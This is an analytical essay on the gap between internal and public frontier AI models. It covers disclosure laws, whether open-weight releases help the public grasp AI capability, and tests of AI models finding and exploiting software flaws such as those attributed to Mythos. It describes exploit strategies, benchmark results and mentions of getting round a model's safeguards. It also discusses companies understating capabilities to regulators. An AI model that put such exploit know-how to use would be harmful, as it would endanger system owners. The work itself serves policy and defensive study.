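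He expects the advantage to shrink at first. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them, and OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months again. But a company whose models greatly speed up its own research could get so far ahead that it no longer faces this pressure. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information."

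If research ran three times as fast, being 2.5 months behind would mean missing as much progress as being 7.5 months behind does now. Shlegeris adds that companies are moving towards finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which show users less of what the underlying model is doing. Gossip between companies might also stop. A company could then make irreversible decisions about an advance before the public learned of it.

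### What companies have to disclose

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's 2025 primer, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know particularly little about such systems, though it also notes that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. Laws have begun to cover internally deployed systems, but they mostly require companies to describe risks and procedures.

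California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes further than most. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they review their safeguards before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of that risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules, but it shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state.

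*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds several weaknesses in these laws. Neither defines "extensively", so a company can argue that it is still only experimenting with a model that hundreds of its engineers use. The quarterly summaries need not include the underlying test results, and neither law provides for anyone to check them. Each company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. Each change may seem too small to report, but by March the model could be much more capable than it was in January.

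The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment, although nobody has tested this. But under the accompanying code of practice, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Before that, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. However, officials would first need to know which companies to ask, and the bill's main penalty applies only to systems that a company releases.

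None of these rules requires a company to publish how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists this among four questions that companies should answer first. The other three cover the companies' safety measures for internal models, the worrying behaviour they look for, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

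Under the proposal, companies would also report what share of their internal computing goes to internal models, because a rising share could show that AI is taking over research. The proposal concedes that publishing this might lead rivals to speed up their own research, and suggests giving the most sensitive figures to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements.

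Benchmark scores would be the most useful part of the proposal for measuring the gap. It calls for results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming. Anyone could use those scores to estimate how far an internal model is ahead of public ones, much as Epoch AI estimates how far open models are behind closed ones. This method would have the same problem as the mathematics tournament, though, because the best models may already be close to the top score on both tests.

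A company could also understate what its models can do, which is a reason to have independent testers evaluate them. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment of the risks of internal use, the first to cover several companies. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, so any of the four could refuse next time.

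## Whether open release below the frontier shrinks the overhang

A company can refuse to let outsiders test its unreleased models, but anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. People who retrain an open model or build tools around it narrow the elicitation gap for models of that ability. People who try it may learn what AI at that level can do, which narrows the awareness gap, and may start using it, which narrows the use gap. But the best closed models are more capable, and people can't learn directly from an open model what those models can do.

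### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the gaps add up. Suppose the frontier rises by 2 points a month on some index of ability. The leading company's internal model is 3 months ahead of the best public model, and the public's idea of what AI can do is 12 months behind the best public model. The public is then 15 months, or 30 points, behind the real frontier.

Developers now release good open models, and the best is 4 months behind the best public closed model. If everyone learns what that open model can do, the awareness lag falls from 12 months to 4, and the total lag falls to 7 months, or 14 points.

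Finally, suppose the leading company reacts by keeping its models private for longer, so that its internal lead grows from 3 months to 10. The total rises to 14 months, or 28 points, nearly what it was at the start.

| Illustrative stage | Internal lead | Awareness lag | Total | Jump in the best public model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before open release | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months (30 points) | 6 points |
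| After open release | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months (14 points) | 6 points |
| After the company withholds for longer | 10 months | 4 months | 14 months (28 points) | 20 points |

The public is slightly better informed at the end than at the start, but most of the remaining gap now comes from the company's unreleased model. When the company releases it, the best public model improves by 20 points at once instead of 6.

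Open release shrinks the total overhang as long as it cuts the awareness lag by more months than it adds to the internal lead. In the example it cuts the lag by 8 months, so the internal lead would have to grow from 3 months to 11 to cancel the benefit. If it cut the lag only from 12 months to 10, an increase in the internal lead from 3 months to 5 would cancel the benefit.

Two of the starting figures are realistic. An internal lead of 3 months is close to the 15 weeks between wide internal use of Mythos and the public release of a model of its class. The 4-month gap between open and closed models is also plausible. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka added that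 companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Nobody has measured the awareness lag, which is assumed to be 12 months. It must vary widely, since a programmer may try a new model on the day it comes out, while someone who judged AI by ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 was about two years behind. The most doubtful assumption is that everybody comes to understand the best open model. Whether they do depends on who uses open models and what they use them for.

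### Who learns from open models

The largest study of this question, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. It found that open models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 percent of the use of open models, and programming made up another 15 to 20 percent.

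Someone who writes a fantasy story with an open model learns that AI can be fluent and inventive, but learns little about how it might break into a bank. But the study probably understates serious use, because OpenRouter can't see models that people run on their own computers. A hospital that downloaded a model to keep its records private would not appear in the data. Software also assigned the categories, using a sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses. Among Chinese open models, programming and technology together already accounted for 39 percent of use, compared with 33 percent for roleplay.

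People tend to pay for a stronger model when the work is hard. In a study of the language model market, Demirer found that programmers relied on models close to the frontier, while people used much weaker ones for roleplay and translation. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models processed nearly 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens even though open ones cost 87 percent less to run. Many of the people with the most demanding work were therefore learning about AI from closed models.

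Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an open model received more requests on OpenRouter than any closed one for the first time. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most often about the cost of computing (27 percent) and about security, privacy or legal compliance (26 percent). Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. The production figure is more credible because Mozilla published it despite campaigning for open AI. Free weights narrow the use gap for teams that can run them, but many teams still lack the hardware or the staff.

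Nearly all this evidence is about programmers. DeepSeek-R1 did reach the general public, but its fame didn't lead many people to use reasoning models elsewhere. More than six months later, hardly any of ChatGPT's free users were choosing them, according to figures Willison quoted. SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration if even some of the Chinese companies that reported deploying DeepSeek were telling the truth.

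Ordinary people seem to learn most about AI from finished products. Andrej Karpathy said that OpenClaw, an AI agent, gave a large group of non-technical people their first experience of the latest agentic models, according to Context Studios' *Why Karpathy Says the OpenClaw Moment Changed AI Perception*. Open weights can help someone build such a product, but few people learn much from the weights themselves. Cutting the awareness lag from 12 months to 4 therefore looks far too optimistic for the general public, though it is more plausible for security specialists.

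### What institutions had learned before April 2026

AI models were finding serious software flaws well before Anthropic announced Mythos. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox dates the first known case of a model finding a previously unknown flaw to 2024, and argues that Mythos was the first to bring the ability to public attention. The security company AISLE had been searching open-source software with AI since mid-2025. By April 2026 it had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 flaws in total across over 30 projects. Semgrep's *Mythos* mentions two researchers who used existing models to find more than 100 bugs in operating-system kernels in 30 days, at about $4 a bug.

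These practitioners had good reason to say that similar ability was already available, at least for finding flaws. But the examples don't show that they learned this from open models. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's closed ones. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) reports that a survey of research on hacking with language models found that only around a quarter of the papers had tested small or locally run models. Most had relied on GPT-4 or similar hosted models.

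People could have learned very little from open models before April about AI's ability to carry out long cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which tests this ability. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model from July, later reached the same threshold. A bank that had followed only open models would have seen the first successes months after the Treasury called the heads of the largest banks to Washington.

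Some officials learned from open models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of open models released between January and September 2025 and measured how far they trailed closed ones. But the institute first published an analysis of that gap in July 2026, so until then organizations such as water companies had no access to its findings, even though anyone could download the models.

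Specialists learned about AI capabilities faster once open models were good enough to be useful. In June 2026 the security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. The release therefore narrowed the awareness gap for both defenders and criminals.

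Defenders also had alternatives when the US government restricted Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 that month. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. A security team that already knew how to use such tools lost less when officials switched off the strongest model. The hurried meetings about Mythos suggest this knowledge had not spread far beyond security teams.

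### Small open models and the Mythos flaws

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos, AISLE was already updating a test of how much of the model's published work cheaper models could repeat. Stanislav Fort, the company's founder, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open, the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The code copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that the data would fit. Fort also told the models what the code was for and that the length of the data came from the network. Each model got one request and no tools.

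All eight models found the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder to find because it depended on very large numbers wrapping around and making two contradictory comparisons both true. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same repair as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, described the code as robust.

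One objection is that Fort had already done much of the searching. Mythos had to find the flaw among thousands of files, while the small models were given the few relevant lines. In the OpenBSD test, the prompt also told them to consider how the comparisons behaved when numbers wrapped around. Fort acknowledged the first limitation, writing that the test did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

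The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader pointed out the problem, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, often with an invented explanation. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion of the test, took this as a sign that the models had barely distinguished safe code from dangerous code. Users of a model that catches every flaw by flagging everything still have to check every line.

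Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models, and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source. Each model made eight attempts per file, 80 in all. The models named the right function (a named section of the program) as their main finding in only three attempts, and never described the flaw completely. They did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism every time.

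AISLE's next test gave the models much less help. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that feeds a model every file in a project. For each file, the model summarizes what the code does and where outside data enters, looks for common kinds of flaws, and then reviews its findings several times. GPT-OSS-120b found the Mythos flaw in all three runs on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Across nine runs on the repaired file, the three open models wrongly reported the flaw only once.

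| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test | The relevant code, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep | The whole file and a plain instruction | Right function as main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Right function as main finding in 1 of 40 runs |
| Fort's second test | The whole file, with automatic briefing and review | All 6 models at least once in 3 runs | No result reported |
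| Vidoc Security | A file that the model first divided into parts | Both models in 3 of 3 runs | Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |

Fort also ran the program on all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. The scan took ten hours and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team reviewed the 30 or 40 that looked most likely, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. Together, the FreeBSD scan, an OpenBSD scan and all the model comparisons cost under $100. Fort made the discoveries with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, but every open model he tried detected the most serious one, a memory error about 26 years old, in at least two of three runs.

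The last row of the table comes from Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, which used closed models that anyone could buy. Vidoc also used them to find a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, but got only partial results on the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. This work concerns the elicitation and awareness gaps in models already on sale, and would have been possible without any open release.

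AISLE, Vidoc Security and Semgrep all sell security tools, and AISLE has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the system surrounding a model matters more than the model. Their results are still consistent with each other. Models that fail when simply asked to find a flaw can succeed when a program briefs them and makes them check their work. Small open models had a real elicitation gap, and Fort narrowed it with about 1,700 lines of code, which he then released for free.

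An open model can occasionally outperform the closed model it supposedly trails. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on ten simulated break-ins, based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. In such cases, an open model can reveal a capability before closed models do.

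None of this reproduced Mythos's most distinctive skill, writing working exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only about 304, so Mythos split the instructions across 15 network requests. When Fort described the problem to the models in his first test, none suggested this. Several proposed other solutions, but nobody checked whether they worked. In ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos took complete control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. Those figures come from *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owners' permission.

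### False reassurance

People used Fort's first test to support a much stronger claim than he had made. The Decoder ran the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, though the article correctly reported most of the test's limits. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that free models already did everything Mythos did. The penetration tester's essay lists several well-known critics who cited the test against Anthropic, and adds that one of them, Bruce Schneier, apparently advises AISLE.

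Open release can make this kind of mistake more likely. Someone who runs the best open model, and has heard that open models have caught up, may believe they have seen the frontier, while someone who uses an old free chatbot may suspect that better models exist. Mozilla's report says that open models "caught up on capability and price", but it also lists areas where closed models still lead. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. A law firm that tried V4-Pro on its case files might decide that AI can't do the work, when a model already on sale could do much more of it.

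A modest difference in ability can also determine whether a long task succeeds. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model must complete every one. A model that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time finishes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it finishes in about 60 percent. With these illustrative numbers, people who test only the weaker model could see it fail almost every time and conclude that they are safe.

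Real tests have produced similar differences. In the simulated network attack that British and American officials used to test Kimi K3, the older GLM-5.2 completed only 11 of the 32 steps on average, fewer than half as many as the best American models, according to NIST. Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos specifically to hack and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A defender who watched only for models built for hacking would have missed that ability. According to Fox, people in the years before Mythos dismissed the growing risk as "just benchmarks" and could defend that view until the risk became obvious.

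Judging one model by another sometimes works, though. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would likely accelerate attacks significantly. In response, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited early tests of other open models, including Kimi K3, which suggested the alarm might exceed the threat. Barry later measured GLM-5.3 itself, and the results supported the calmer view of how close it was to the frontier. That view would still have been a poor guide to the closed models ahead of it.

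### What open release does to closed developers

The last stage of the worked example assumed that open release makes a company keep its models private for longer, but competition could lead it to release them sooner. If customers can get nearly the same quality from a free model, a company that holds back its best one risks losing them.

SemiAnalysis calculated that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the 2022–2024 period to 120 days in the next, when reasoning models led, and to 51 days in the most recent. Open models also caught up faster in each period. But OpenAI and Anthropic were competing fiercely with each other, which could explain the faster releases even without open models. Frequent releases don't prove that the internal lead is short, because a company could release a model every 51 days and still have finished each one ten months earlier.

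Known delays are better evidence, but there are few. OpenAI held back GPT-4 and its first reasoning model for much longer than Anthropic held back Mythos, although open models were closer to the frontier by the time of Mythos. The worked example assumes the opposite. It would be rash to call this a trend, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI won't say how long they had been using the models that found weaknesses in cryptography.

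Distillation gives companies a reason to withhold their best models. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. If a rival copies a hosted model and keeps the copy private, the developer has one stronger competitor, but if the rival publishes the weights, any company that can run them could compete. A developer that fears this may sell a weaker version and keep the best model for its own staff.

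The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest exploits. Closed developers had restricted their best hacking models and blocked many requests for exploits, so a rival training on their models' answers may have had few exploits to learn from. If so, withholding worked, and companies have an incentive to do more of it. However, distillation can't fully explain the strength of Chinese models, because GLM 5.1 did better on the simulated break-ins than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it allegedly copied.

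Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos was to give defenders a head start. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the company was also waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. The prospect of an openly released equivalent strengthens the case for a head start but also limits how long one is useful. Open release could therefore lengthen the internal lead for dangerous skills and shorten it for ordinary ones. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger.

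### Publishing results and testing unreleased models

A company can narrow the awareness gap at the frontier by publishing what its internal model can do. Suppose the company in the worked example publishes honest test results one month after finishing a model. People who read and understand them are then one month, or 2 points, behind the frontier, even if the company never releases the model. An open model that trails the frontier by 4 months cannot bring them that close.

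Published scores can also mislead people if the tests measure the wrong ability. According to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos and GPT-5.5 had seemed about equal at hacking partly because the benchmarks people cited measured general hacking or work with known flaws, not the discovery and exploitation of new ones. XBOW, a company that tests AI models for security work, found that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

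Outsiders can't check claims about a model they can't access. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that by August 2026, security companies were advertising products as ready for "Mythos-class" threats, even though nobody had defined the term. Semgrep ran Mythos and 22 other combinations of models and tools on the same test. The test covered one common type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The comparison is narrow, but it gave people something they could check instead of a marketing label.

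Partners who use a restricted model for real work can provide evidence that short benchmark tests don't, such as how much repair work a software company should expect. In April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them.

A few outside testers with limited time can miss abilities that thousands of users would find, so open models are better for that kind of exploration. Fort could run his scanner on open models without asking permission, and other people can now adapt it to stronger models. Schools and hospitals can also practise with an open model, but not with a list of scores.

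Together, the two kinds of exposure make up for each other's shortcomings. A hospital that uses GLM-5.2 to attack a copy of its own network learns which weaknesses that model can exploit, and can then repair them. The British and American test results show how much further the best closed models can get, which gives the hospital a reason not to assume that everything GLM-5.2 failed to reach is safe.
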